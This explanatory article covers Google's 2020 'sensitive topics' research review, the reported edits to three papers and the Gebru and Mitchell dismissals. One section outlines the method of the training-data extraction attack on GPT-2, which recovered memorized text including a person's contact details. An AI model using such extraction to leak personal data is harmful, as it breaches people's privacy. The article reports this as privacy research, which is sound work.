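# Google's 2020 "sensitive topics" review and the pressure to "strike a positive tone" in research papers

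## What was the "sensitive topics" review?

The "sensitive topics" review was an internal check that Google introduced in 2020, on top of its standard pre-release review of all research papers. It asked scientists to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain listed subjects. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin made the review public on 23 December 2020 in a Reuters news story, *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. They reported that in at least three cases Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

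Three weeks earlier, Timnit Gebru had left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, software trained on huge collections of writing to produce text. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, about twelve people who studied the social effects of AI. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new review, so it is safer to treat the two separately at first.

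Most public knowledge of how the review worked in 2020 comes from this one story, on which Google declined to comment. The reporters drew on internal webpages, correspondence between researchers and reviewers, and interviews with current and former staff. These sources do not all support the same claims, and some claims are much firmer than others.

### Why Google publishes research at all

Google pays its AI researchers far more than universities do but lets them share much of what they find. In *We're driven by unrelenting curiosities*, Google explains that sharing knowledge speeds up progress for everyone and also brings "many important benefits to Google", including new collaborations and a better sense of how good its own research is.

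*Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), a blog essay by Modern Descartes, gives less lofty reasons for publishing research. Its author had worked at Google Brain, then the company's best-known AI lab, and wrote the essay around the time of being laid off. Published papers bring prestige, which makes it easier to hire engineers by the thousand. Secrecy protects less than it seems to, because researchers can quit and take their knowledge with them. A published idea can also steer a whole field in a direction that suits Google. The essay's example is the transformer, a design for language software that Google researchers published in 2017. Work on language processing took off, and Google was one of the few companies with enough computers and users to profit from it on a large scale.

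According to the essay, Google for some time tied researchers' promotions to recognition from outside the company. A scientist whose paper got stuck in review therefore also risked missing a promotion.

All of this depends on outsiders taking the papers for science, which Google encouraged them to do. Google (2017) told readers of its research blog that Brain researchers "set their own agendas", and in December 2020, as Dave and Dastin noted, it still promised scientists "substantial" freedom on its website. In its statement of research philosophy, Google mainly describes freedom to work on problems without an immediate use in a product. Many industrial scientists lack that freedom, but it does not guarantee that findings will be published unedited.

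Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of research, said Google had produced more than 200 papers in a year on developing AI responsibly, among more than 1,000 projects in total. Google's *A decade in deep learning, and what's next* (2021) gives similar figures of nearly 1,000 papers a year, about 200 of them on responsible AI. Dean also pointed to "a strong track record of publishing work that challenges the status quo" in a public note quoted in Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (2020).

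The figure of 200 should be read with care, though. In Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), a similar total covers "research papers and articles" on ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security. Examples include methods for making software fairer and a collection of 3,000 fake videos for training detectors. Such work is useful and seldom embarrasses anyone. The total does not show how many of the papers involved looking for faults in Google's own products, the kind of research most likely to run into trouble with the company.

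### The standard publication review

Google already reviewed papers internally before 2020. Dean described the procedure in an email to staff, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Every paper bound for an outside journal or conference had to pass this review, and authors had to allow two weeks for it. Reviewers often asked for changes and judged some papers unsuitable for submission. This standard publication review was in addition to peer review, in which a journal or conference has outside researchers assess the work.

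It is less clear what the internal reviewers looked for. Eight current and former employees told Dave and Dastin that the standard review guarded against pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets. Similarly, Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google Brain in Montreal, wrote in a comment reprinted by the newsletter Dynamically Typed that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Dean's email implies a broader test, because he faults Gebru's paper for ignoring relevant research and presents that judgement as part of the regular process.

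Staff also disputed the two-week rule. Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group that had organised protests at the company since 2018, published figures on internal approvals in a letter that Vice reported. Most approvals came right before the deadline, and 41 percent came after it. The group was defending Gebru and had good reason to choose favourable figures, but these fit Le Roux's description of a fairly light check with a strict rule that reviewers did not usually enforce. Le Roux worried that such a rule lets managers decide when to enforce it and against whom.

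### What the new review added

The new procedure began much earlier in a project. According to the internal webpages, researchers were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing a listed subject, so the first consultation could happen before there was a draft. Three current employees told Reuters that the policy started in June 2020, but the reporters could not date the webpage.

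Gebru's last email to colleagues, which Platformer also published, gives some idea of what early consultation could be like. Gebru had told the public relations and policy staff about the language-model paper before writing it. Two months later they had sent no feedback, only requests for updates. The email doesn't show whether they were acting under the new policy or out of older habit.

After a paper was written, the "sensitive topics" process added a round of scrutiny to the standard review. All eight current and former employees described this step, which makes it the best-supported part of the story.

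Even then, a manager could intervene. In the summer of 2020, a senior manager reviewed a soon-to-be-published study of recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video or article for a user. The manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean they should "hide from the real challenges". Someone with access to the correspondence read the message to the reporters.

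The headline phrase, "strike a positive tone," came from one manager's comments on one paper. The policy wording that Dave and Dastin quote does not tell authors to be positive, and they do not say whether the manager was applying the policy or just exercising a senior person's usual influence. The difference affects the remedy, because Google could quickly rewrite a written rule, but that would not change any shared sense among managers of what a Google paper should sound like.

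### The listed subjects and the stated reason

The list ran to dozens of subjects. Those that Reuters named fall into a few rough groups:

- Google's own business: bias in Google services, and systems that recommend or personalise web content.
- The analysis of people: face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that infers feelings or opinions, usually from text), and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.
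- Countries and public controversies: China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19.
- Industries and their data: oil, insurance, telecoms, home security, self-driving vehicles and location data.

Some of these topics would make any large company's lawyers nervous. A paper that sorts people by political affiliation can break privacy law in some places, and a careless sentence about COVID-19 in 2020 could have done harm. But bias in Google services is sensitive because it concerns the company's own conduct, and the people best placed to study it are employees who can see the systems from inside.

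Read literally, the second group on the list covered a good part of all fairness research, including much of the Ethical AI team's ordinary work, whether or not a study criticised Google. Researchers generally have to sort results by gender or race to find out whether software treats women worse than men, or Black people worse than white people.

Google explained on one of its internal pages that advances in technology and a more complex outside world increasingly meant that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Ethical and legal problems can involve harm to other people, so a check for them is easy to defend, but reputation and, in large part, regulation concern the company's own interests. Dave and Dastin point out that authorities in the United States and elsewhere were proposing rules for AI at the time, and that some cited scientific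 studies showing that facial analysis and other AI can perpetuate bias or erode privacy. A paper by Google's staff could therefore become evidence for rules that Google would have to obey.

As Reuters describes the procedure, the same consultation covered all four concerns. This gave reviewers no evident reason to keep them apart, though they may have done so in practice.

### Vetting before 2020

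Google had hesitated over this kind of research well before it had a formal list of sensitive topics. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, published in Wired, Simonite (2021) traced the hesitation back to the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning, in 2016. The paper examined how systems that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will default, could treat people equally regardless of race, gender or religion. Internal deliberations delayed it for months. Managers were unsure whether Google should join a public discussion of how computer code can discriminate.

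Mitchell joined Google that same year and had a similar experience with a first paper there, on making smile detectors work equally well for people of different races and genders. Mitchell had chosen smiles partly because people like them, but there were still rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss gender and race. Simonite writes that more conventional AI projects did not seem to meet the same hesitancy. The smile paper would have touched at least three sensitive topics on the 2020 list: faces, race and gender.

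One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, which the employee described as the company's most entrenched and powerful organisations. The employee was anonymous and spoke after the Gebru affair had soured many people on the company. Other Google researchers gave a milder account, saying that AI papers quite often ran into corporate sensitivities before release but that authors could usually work through the objections. Both accounts describe pressure that existed without a special policy. In 2020, Google put some of that pressure into a written policy, with named departments and a list of topics.

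By then, Google also had a more public kind of review. In June 2018, after staff protests over a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it adopted a set of AI Principles. It later let any employee request a review of a product or paper against them. In an example Google gives from early 2020, a researcher working with the University of California, Berkeley, had found five ways to fool software that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Publishing the methods could help both forgers and people who build detectors. The reviewers approved the paper but withheld the model the researchers had used.

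That case is a fair argument for internal review in general, because the reviewers weighed a danger to the public against a public benefit, and the finding was still published. Google lists the team behind such reviews as social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, technical experts, and advisers on law, policy and privacy. It does not mention public relations staff, who were involved in the "sensitive topics" procedure from the start.

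### What is not known

The review's existence is not in doubt. Google would not discuss it in December 2020, but Dean later referred to the "sensitive topics" review by name at a staff meeting, in a leaked recording that the technology site Fudzilla described. The review's scale is less clear. Reuters named fewer than twenty of the dozens of subjects on the list, and did not say how many papers went through the review, how many authors changed their text as a result, or how many papers Google stopped. Reuters also did not explain who made the final decision when researchers and reviewers disagreed.

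The count of "at least three" cases is a minimum and cannot be turned into a rate. It looks small against 200 papers a year, but the reporters could find only cases that somebody was willing to talk about, and staff who talk to the press about internal reviews take a risk. Four staff researchers, including Mitchell, told Dave and Dastin that they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of the harms of technology. Mitchell said that if the company blocked papers on grounds out of line with high-quality peer review, it was getting into "a serious problem of censorship". These four were close to the work, but they cannot speak for a research division of that size.

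The early consultation makes any count even harder. If the legal team tells a researcher that a study of bias in YouTube would be awkward, and the researcher picks another subject, there is no draft for a reporter to compare with a published version.

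## What was changed in the three papers?

Reporters learned at least part of what three of the papers had said before they were changed. Dave and Dastin read a draft of the first and relied on one source for the second. For the third, they relied on a person familiar with the draft, and an angry internal email gave more detail two months later. All three papers had co-authors at other institutions, so Google was also reviewing the work of people it did not employ.

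### The paper on recommendation systems

A senior manager asked for a "positive tone" in a paper about making recommendation systems serve human values and not just collect clicks. The manager also wanted the paper to keep the real challenges in, so the message as a whole was a fairly mild instruction about tone.

The authors' changes went further than that. One of the researchers later wrote to the reviewers that they had "updated to remove all references to Google products". The draft had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns. The quoted part of the manager's message does not include this request, and Dave and Dastin do not say who made it.

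They also compared a passage of the draft with the published text. In both versions the authors were describing what recommendation systems can promote:

| Draft | Published version, 2020 |
|---|---|
| "disinformation" | "accurate information" |
| "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" | "fairness" |
| "insufficient diversity of content" | "diversity of content" |
| "political polarization" (as something the systems can lead to) | no counterpart in the words Reuters quotes |

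The revision replaced three harms with their opposites, which removed the warning. The new sentence isn't false, since the same software can spread both accurate and inaccurate information.

A later version makes the change look a little less crude. In *What are you optimizing for?* (July 2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had argued for giving recommendation systems extra objectives, including accurate information, fairness, diversity of content, and less addiction and polarisation. If the 2020 sentence had the same structure, it set out goals for designers and did not claim that the systems already met them, so Reuters' paraphrase would make it sound more positive than it was.

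The 2021 text also criticises the industry. Stray and colleagues complain that companies tackle problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and focus on the ones designers can see for themselves. A company that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time spent in its app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They find the "most troubling side effects" in passive designs such as endless feeds and autoplay.

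The case studies don't name YouTube, though many readers will think of it at that point. They discuss Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and some smaller services. The closest they come to Google is a model for detecting toxic comments, made by Jigsaw, a Google unit that the authors don't identify as such. The authors add that such classifiers can misjudge what people write in ways biased by race and gender.

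There may be a respectable reason for leaving YouTube out. Employees who write about their own company's product can give away confidential details, and outsiders may mistake their opinions for the company's. The omission is still odd, because a paper with two Google authors examined how other companies had repaired their systems but left out one of the largest systems.

Readers in 2020 could not see that oddity because the published version did not credit the Google researchers, and Dave and Dastin could not find out why it left them out. The July 2021 version restores two of the five authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, with a footnote saying that earlier versions had withheld their names "by determination of their employer". The footnote does not name the employer, but it was almost certainly Google, since Reuters had already reported that the missing researchers worked there. The footnote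 makes it unlikely that the two removed their own names in protest at the edits, though it doesn't give the employer's reasons.

### The paper that mentioned Google Translate

Reuters did not name the second paper but described it as a December 2020 paper on AI for understanding a foreign language. According to Dave and Dastin's source, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at the request of company reviewers. In the published version, the reporters found a statement that the authors had used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, the phrase "review and fix inaccurate translations".

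That exact phrase appears in *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 11 December 2020), directly after a sentence that names Google Translate. The paper also fits the rest of the description, since it presents a set of tests of how well software understands Persian and three of its 25 authors worked at Google. It is almost certainly the paper Reuters meant, although the identification depends on matching the wording.

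The researchers saved labour by running an existing English collection of sentence pairs through Google Translate and having Persian speakers correct the results. The pairs test whether software can tell if the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. About 66.4 percent of the translated items needed some correction. The figure was 65.6 percent for another test, on whether two questions mean the same thing.

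Khashabi and colleagues do not say how serious the errors were, and some corrections may have been trivial. But readers can work out that roughly two in three machine translations needed a change, which is more informative than any adjective the reviewers might have toned down. The draft sentence has not been published, so outsiders cannot judge how much softer the final one is. This case has the weakest evidence of the three and shows the least harm to the paper.

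The paper also shows how easily harmless work could involve subjects on Google's list of sensitive topics. It deals with the main language of Iran, tests sentiment analysis, and uses passages from the Quran and the Bible to test translation. Iran, sentiment analysis and religion were all on the list. Reuters does not report whether any of them triggered the review.

Google evidently allowed at least some papers to name its products. The ParsiNLU paper describes collecting questions from Google's search suggestions and finding answers through Google's search results. Neither description reflects badly on the company.

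### The paper on training data extraction

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2020), is the best-documented case. It showed that a language model can output passages of its training text word for word. Many researchers had assumed that large models did not do this to any significant degree, because they train on so much text and see most of it only a few times. Four of the twelve authors worked at Google. The others were at Stanford, Berkeley, Northeastern, Harvard, Apple and OpenAI, which built GPT-2, the model the paper attacked.

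The researchers first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, 200,000 by each of three methods. They then looked for passages that were very predictable for GPT-2 but not by a second measure, such as a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program. GPT-2 had probably memorized these passages. The second measure was needed because some text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a single repeated phrase, is easy for any model to predict.

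"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" examined 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2, searching the web for each and checking likely matches against the original training data with OpenAI's help. It confirmed that 604 of them, about a third, were memorized. With the best combination of methods, the share was 67 percent. The memorized passages included news, software code and one person's name, address, phone and fax numbers, which the paper printed in redacted form with that person's permission.

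Some memorization is worse than others. In the paper, a passage is "k-eidetic memorized" if someone can get the model to output it and it appears in at most k training documents. GPT-2 can recite a standard software licence that occurs thousands of times on the web, but k is large in that case and nobody's privacy suffers. When k is close to 1, the model may be repeating something that one person posted once.

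A person familiar with the draft told Dave and Dastin that it described how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. An employee called the internal review a "long-haul", with more than 100 email exchanges between researchers and reviewers. The authors removed the references to these legal risks, and the paper came out on 14 December 2020.

### The lawyers' edits

On 8 February 2021, Nicholas Carlini, the paper's first author, sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words on what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* later that month described the email, along with a recording of a staff meeting. According to Carlini, the lawyers had required the authors to:

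- change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks"
- delete references to Google technology
- delete the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content
- delete the words "breach" and "sensitive".

If academics call something worrying and a Google lawyer makes them "sound nicer", Carlini wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in".

Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It told Reuters that it had no issue with the paper's topics, but had edited the paper thoroughly because it found some legal terms used inaccurately. In the reply Reuters reported, Google did not deny any particular edit.

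This explanation is reasonable for some of the list. "Breach" has a defined meaning in European privacy law, and lawyers often use "sensitive" for special kinds of personal data, such as health records. A computer scientist can easily use either word too loosely. Whether a leaked passage infringes copyright is also a legal question, and the researchers were not lawyers. But "concerns" is not a legal term, so changing it to "considerations" does not fix a legal error. A lawyer can also help correct mistakes in a legal discussion without removing the discussion.

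In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) makes a point that helps Google a little. He explains that he looks for leaks of personal information, whereas copyright lawyers mostly care about expressive works such as novels and paintings. The 604 passages are also not an estimate of how much GPT-2 had memorized, because the team stopped at what it could check by hand. He adds that he has no training in law, but lawyers on both sides of copyright cases cite his papers, which suggests why a company that builds such models would read a draft like this one closely.

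### Comparing the edits with the published text

Much of what Carlini listed is still in the paper. Carlini and colleagues write of "ethical concerns" and call extraction attacks "significantly more dangerous" than attacks that recover only a fuzzy likeness of the data. They describe one result as their "most obviously-sensitive attack". They place memorizing a private person's name and phone number at the "worrying end of the spectrum". They also name a Google product, Gmail's automatic sentence completion, as an example of a model trained on private messages.

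The email therefore can't be a list of words that the lawyers removed throughout the paper. They may have objected only to particular sentences, or the authors may have won some words back during those 100 exchanges. It is impossible to tell without the draft. The paper does say that extracting private messages would "break data confidentiality", where "breach" would be the more usual verb, but this is only a hint that the wording was changed.

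The paper's abstract also changed. Schneier (2021) copied it in full in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* on 7 January 2021, when one sentence began "For example, we find that larger models are more vulnerable". In the June 2021 revision, the same sentence begins with "Worryingly".

No known source explains this change. The authors may have restored a word that the lawyers had taken out, particularly as "worrying" was one of the words Carlini defended in the email. But authors often revise an abstract between versions, and "worrying" had been acceptable elsewhere in the December text. At most, the change shows that a reader could not tell from "For example" that somebody might have preferred a stronger opening.

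The published paper retains clearer signs of the copyright discussion. In their introduction, Carlini and colleagues quote what they call the prevailing wisdom, that "the degree of copying" from any single work is likely to be tiny. They identify the source only by its number in the reference list. It is a submission to the US patent office by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which was arguing that training AI on copyrighted works can be lawful. Carlini and colleagues refute the factual claim but do not mention copyright law.

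The paper also contains evidence that copyright is relevant. It reports 31 samples of memorized source code, many of which could be extended to recover thousands of nearly exact lines. The model almost never reproduced the original authorship notice or terms of use along with the code. A privacy researcher might not see the significance of this as quickly as a lawyer would.

### Two blog posts about one paper

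Two blog posts give a better idea of what the paper might have discussed. Google published its own, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020), on 15 December 2020, the day after the paper came out. Carlini explains the attack clearly and does not play down the problem. He writes that leaks "may be a concern for all large language models" and mentions "sensitive data", so Google allowed the words "concern" and "sensitive" on its own blog.

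Copyright, European privacy law and Gmail do not come up, though. JavaScript code appears in a list of what the model had memorized, without any comment on who owns it. The only Google product discussed is a software tool for training models with more privacy, which Carlini recommends as a partial remedy.

Four co-authors outside Google wrote the other post, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), for a blog at Berkeley. Schneier quoted from it on 7 January 2021, and AIhub reprinted it in February. The post discusses both legal subjects at length. Under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and keep it secure. The four argue that a model that memorizes the data probably fails the security requirement. They also ask whether a person who demands deletion could force a company to retrain its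 model from scratch.

On copyright, they show the page of Harry Potter that Reuters mentioned. Given the opening of a chapter, GPT-3 reproduced about 240 words before its first mistake. But the paper studied GPT-2, and GPT-3 is 100 times larger, so the page could have been left out for ordinary scientific reasons. The GPT-2 examples are less striking but more relevant. GPT-2 reproduced 264 lines of code from Bitcoin software with six small errors, and 1,446 lines of a video game's settings file almost perfectly.

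Wallace and colleagues then return to the patent office submission and name its author. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and OpenAI had both defended training on copyrighted works partly by arguing that models do not repeat them. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "seem to weaken this line of argument", but they leave the legal question open.

This post may not reproduce what was cut from the draft. Researchers often speculate more freely on a blog, and the authors may have written these passages from scratch. But the post covers the same two subjects that the authors reportedly cut from the paper, so the review did not keep the legal argument from the public. The argument appeared without peer review, in a blog post that other scientists are less likely to cite.

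### What a reader could have noticed

The reported edits were of five kinds, and some were much easier to spot than others.

| Kind of edit | What happened | Could a reader of the published paper have noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Harms became goals, and "concerns" became "considerations" | No, because a mild word looks like the authors' own choice |
| Product names | YouTube disappeared from the recommendation paper | Only by wondering why such a large service was missing |
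| Author credit | The recommendation paper appeared without its Google authors | Not from the list of names; the 2021 footnote disclosed it |
| Legal analysis | Copyright and European privacy law dropped out of the extraction paper | Hardly, except by comparing it with the co-authors' blog post |
| Findings | The authors no longer said that the model leaked copyrighted content | Partly, since the memorized code was still there |

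Peer review would have done little to reveal these changes, because outside reviewers assess the text they receive and have no reason to suspect that blunt wording was made more cautious.

Neither Reuters' sources nor Carlini, in his email as Reuters reported it, accused Google of altering a measurement. An attentive reader could still use the numbers to work out some of what the edited text left out, such as how often Google Translate needed correcting. But the recommendation paper reported no measurements of its own, so once the authors had reworded the warning about disinformation and unfair results, readers could not recover the original warning from the text.

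## How does the Timnit Gebru dispute fit in, and what did Google do next?

Timnit Gebru left Google on 2 December 2020, after a dispute over a paper that the company had already approved. A senior manager had ordered the Google authors to withdraw the paper or take their names off it, whereas reviewers of the three papers that Reuters described had asked for changes to the text.

### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

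In September 2020, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible AI teams had attended, but nobody from the Ethical AI team was invited. That month, according to Simonite, Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they decided to write about the ethics of these models. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other colleagues.

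Their paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", surveyed earlier research and reported no new experiments. The title compares a language model to a parrot, which can repeat bad language without knowing what it implies. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarised a draft, which had 128 references and described four main risks:

- **Cost.** Training uses a great deal of electricity. The draft cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and collaborators, who estimated that training one model with an automated search for its best design would emit 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five average American cars over their lifetimes.
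- **Data.** Collections of text too large for anyone to check will contain racist and sexist language, and little from people with poor internet access.
- **Research effort.** Work on models that manipulate language well takes effort away from models that might understand it, or that could learn from smaller, better-chosen data.
- **Illusion of meaning.** Fluent text can fool people, and mistakes can do harm. In 2017, Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

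Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road". But it mentioned BERT, the company's own language model, more than a dozen times, and Google was using BERT in its search engine.

### From approval to an order to withdraw

Gebru told Dean about the project in October, and he replied that it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive on one of Google's internal review panels, who asked for a copy.

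Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval shortly after midnight, according to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru's team at Google is going public with their side* (2020). Nearly 30 people at Google had assessed the paper before it entered the formal approval system, according to a letter by Gebru's colleagues reported by VentureBeat. These details come from Gebru's side, but Dean also acknowledged in his email that the paper had approval when the authors sent it to a conference.

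Six weeks later, on 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting with about two and a half hours' notice. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable. The authors had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

Kacholia then gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it aloud to her but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes from the time, the document contained no requests for specific edits. Its criticisms were that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak. It also included the claim that Google had "engineered" all its uses of language models to avoid the problems.

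Google later told Simonite that managers had not been more open partly because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company. The secrecy left the authors without a written list of errors to correct.

Gebru had expected an argument about wording. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Google had previously "watered down the research results a lot" after talks with public relations and policy staff. She therefore spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to ask what the managers wanted changed. Kacholia responded on the Monday, asking only for confirmation that Gebru had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

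### Did Gebru resign, or did Google fire her?

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday, 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team.

The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Gebru described the order and the confidential feedback, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results, and to think about pressure from outside the company instead. Dean later told staff that she had urged them to stop work on diversity programmes, a broader request than the one in the email Platformer published.

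Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google maintains that Gebru resigned. According to Dean, she said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, so the company accepted her decision. Gebru says that Google fired her, and that she had only proposed to discuss a leaving date after her holiday. She told NPR Illinois that her team coined the verb "resignated" to describe what Google had done to her.

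"Fired" seems a better description than "resigned" of how Gebru's job ended. She had written that she might leave, but Google chose the date and closed her corporate account before she got back. It also cited her conduct as a reason for acting quickly, which a company doesn't need to do if it is only accepting a resignation.

The reason for Gebru's firing is less clear. Kacholia's complaint in her message was about the email to the mailing list, and Gebru had clashed with management for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees. Simonite also reports a theory that rival responsible AI teams with closer ties to Google's products felt the authors were intruding on their territory. It remains unclear who decided to stop the paper.

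### Dean's objections to the paper

Dean argued that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, not the required two weeks. Gebru's colleagues pointed to their figures on late approvals and said there was "no hard requirement" for two weeks' notice. Press reports do not give the number of papers or the period the figures covered. Even if the rule was strict, somebody at Google had waived it by approving the paper.

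Dean also objected to the paper's content. He said it discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored later work that made them much more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without covering recent methods for reducing it. MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention several attempts to shrink models and measure their bias, and that it argued these were not enough. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references.

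At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean made a more serious complaint. He said it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring more accurate figures, Reuters reported. He was probably referring to Strubell's estimate, because Gebru responded by defending the citation of a paper that many of Google's peer institutions had also cited. If Dean was right about the size of the error, Google had a good scientific reason to ask for a correction.

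Google had much less reason to demand the paper's withdrawal. Energy use took up part of one of its eight sections, and researchers told Simonite that complaints about citations typically lead to revisions. There was also time to revise, since the final version was not due until more than a month after the order.

The conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing (FAccT) accepted the paper, which counts against Dean's claim that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". But Gebru had co-founded the organisation behind the conference and Mitchell was one of the conference's programme chairs, so the acceptance is weaker evidence than it would be from a conference without such ties.

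### Was this the "sensitive topics" review?

Dave and Dastin could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review, and no other source shows that it did. Dean described the second look at the paper as part of Google's "regular process". The subjects Reuters named from the list include bias in Google services but not large language models, though the list had dozens of other entries.

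The two affairs overlap in timing, people and subject. The new policy reportedly began in June 2020, four months before Gebru submitted her paper. Mitchell co-wrote that paper and was one of the four researchers who criticised the reviews to Reuters. The paper on training data extraction, which also went through a long struggle with reviewers, concerned the same kind of model as Gebru's and came out 12 days after she left.

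The recommendation paper first appeared without credit to its Google authors, and "Stochastic Parrots" would also have had no visible link to the company if Gebru's team had agreed to remove their names. Mitchell's name came off, on company orders according to her attorney, but a version released in January 2021 listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author.

These similarities suggest that managers had the same worries in both affairs, but they are not evidence that Google followed the same procedure in both. Someone could also object to Google's treatment of Gebru and still think a special review for sensitive subjects was reasonable.

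### Protests and a second dismissal

By the morning of 4 December, more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google staff, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to Kahn's *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (2020). The signatories asked Google to explain how it had rejected the paper and to make an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". By 15 December, more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed.

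The Ethical AI team wrote separately to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Fortune (2020) reported that they wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job and commit publicly to academic integrity, and wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise. They wrote that their research had to be able to "contest the company's short-term interests". Allyn (2020) reported in *Google employees demand company rehire Black scientist who spoke up about diversity* that Pichai had already told staff the episode had "seeded doubts" about their place at Google, and had apologised for that.

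David Baker, an engineering director, left after 16 years at Google, saying that Gebru's dismissal had "extinguished" his desire to stay. Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, quit over the treatment of Gebru and April Christina Curley, a diversity recruiter, according to The Verge's *Two Google engineers quit over firing of ethical AI leader Timnit Gebru*. Bengio later resigned after 14 years and joined Apple.

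Mitchell had written a script to search her company email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit*, the company cited several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and "private data of other employees".

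Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. That explains her motive but does not answer the security charge, and many companies would discipline an employee who copied other people's private data. Her dismissal was one consequence of the Gebru dispute, but it was not about the content of a paper, so it reveals little about how Google reviewed research.

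### The response from outside

Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. Some researchers refused to review Google's papers for conferences, which rely on volunteer reviewers. VentureBeat reported the refusals but did not say how many there were. This form of protest was awkward because Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation, and the refusals affected authors who had nothing to do with the dispute.

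FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship a little over a week after Google dismissed Mitchell. Its organisers said that having Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community", according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*. DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, was also a sponsor, so the conference had not cut all its financial ties to Google. In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, published a joint statement of concern about keeping Google Research as a sponsor.

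In March, Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, turned down a Google grant of up to $60,000. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money* reported that he had applied in late November, days before Gebru's exit, because he thought Google was building a strong ethical AI team.

These events damaged Google's standing among the researchers it wanted to hire and work with, though they were unlikely to hurt it financially. Dean admitted in May that the company had taken a "reputational hit" with people interested in AI ethics.

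### What Google changed

In February 2021, Google began by putting Croak in charge of ten responsible AI teams, about 100 engineers in all, including what was left of Gebru and Mitchell's group. Dean announced that an internal review of Gebru's exit had finished, and said he was sorry that Google had not handled the exit "with more sensitivity". The company would also start to consider progress on diversity when judging top executives' performance.

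At the February staff meeting where he criticised the environmental data, Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that self-critical research causes discomfort and that "we need to be comfortable with that discomfort". Carlini had sent his email about the lawyers' edits less than three weeks before the meeting.

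Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire that would assess a project's risks and help scientists through the reviews. She said Google planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of June and that most papers would need no extra vetting.

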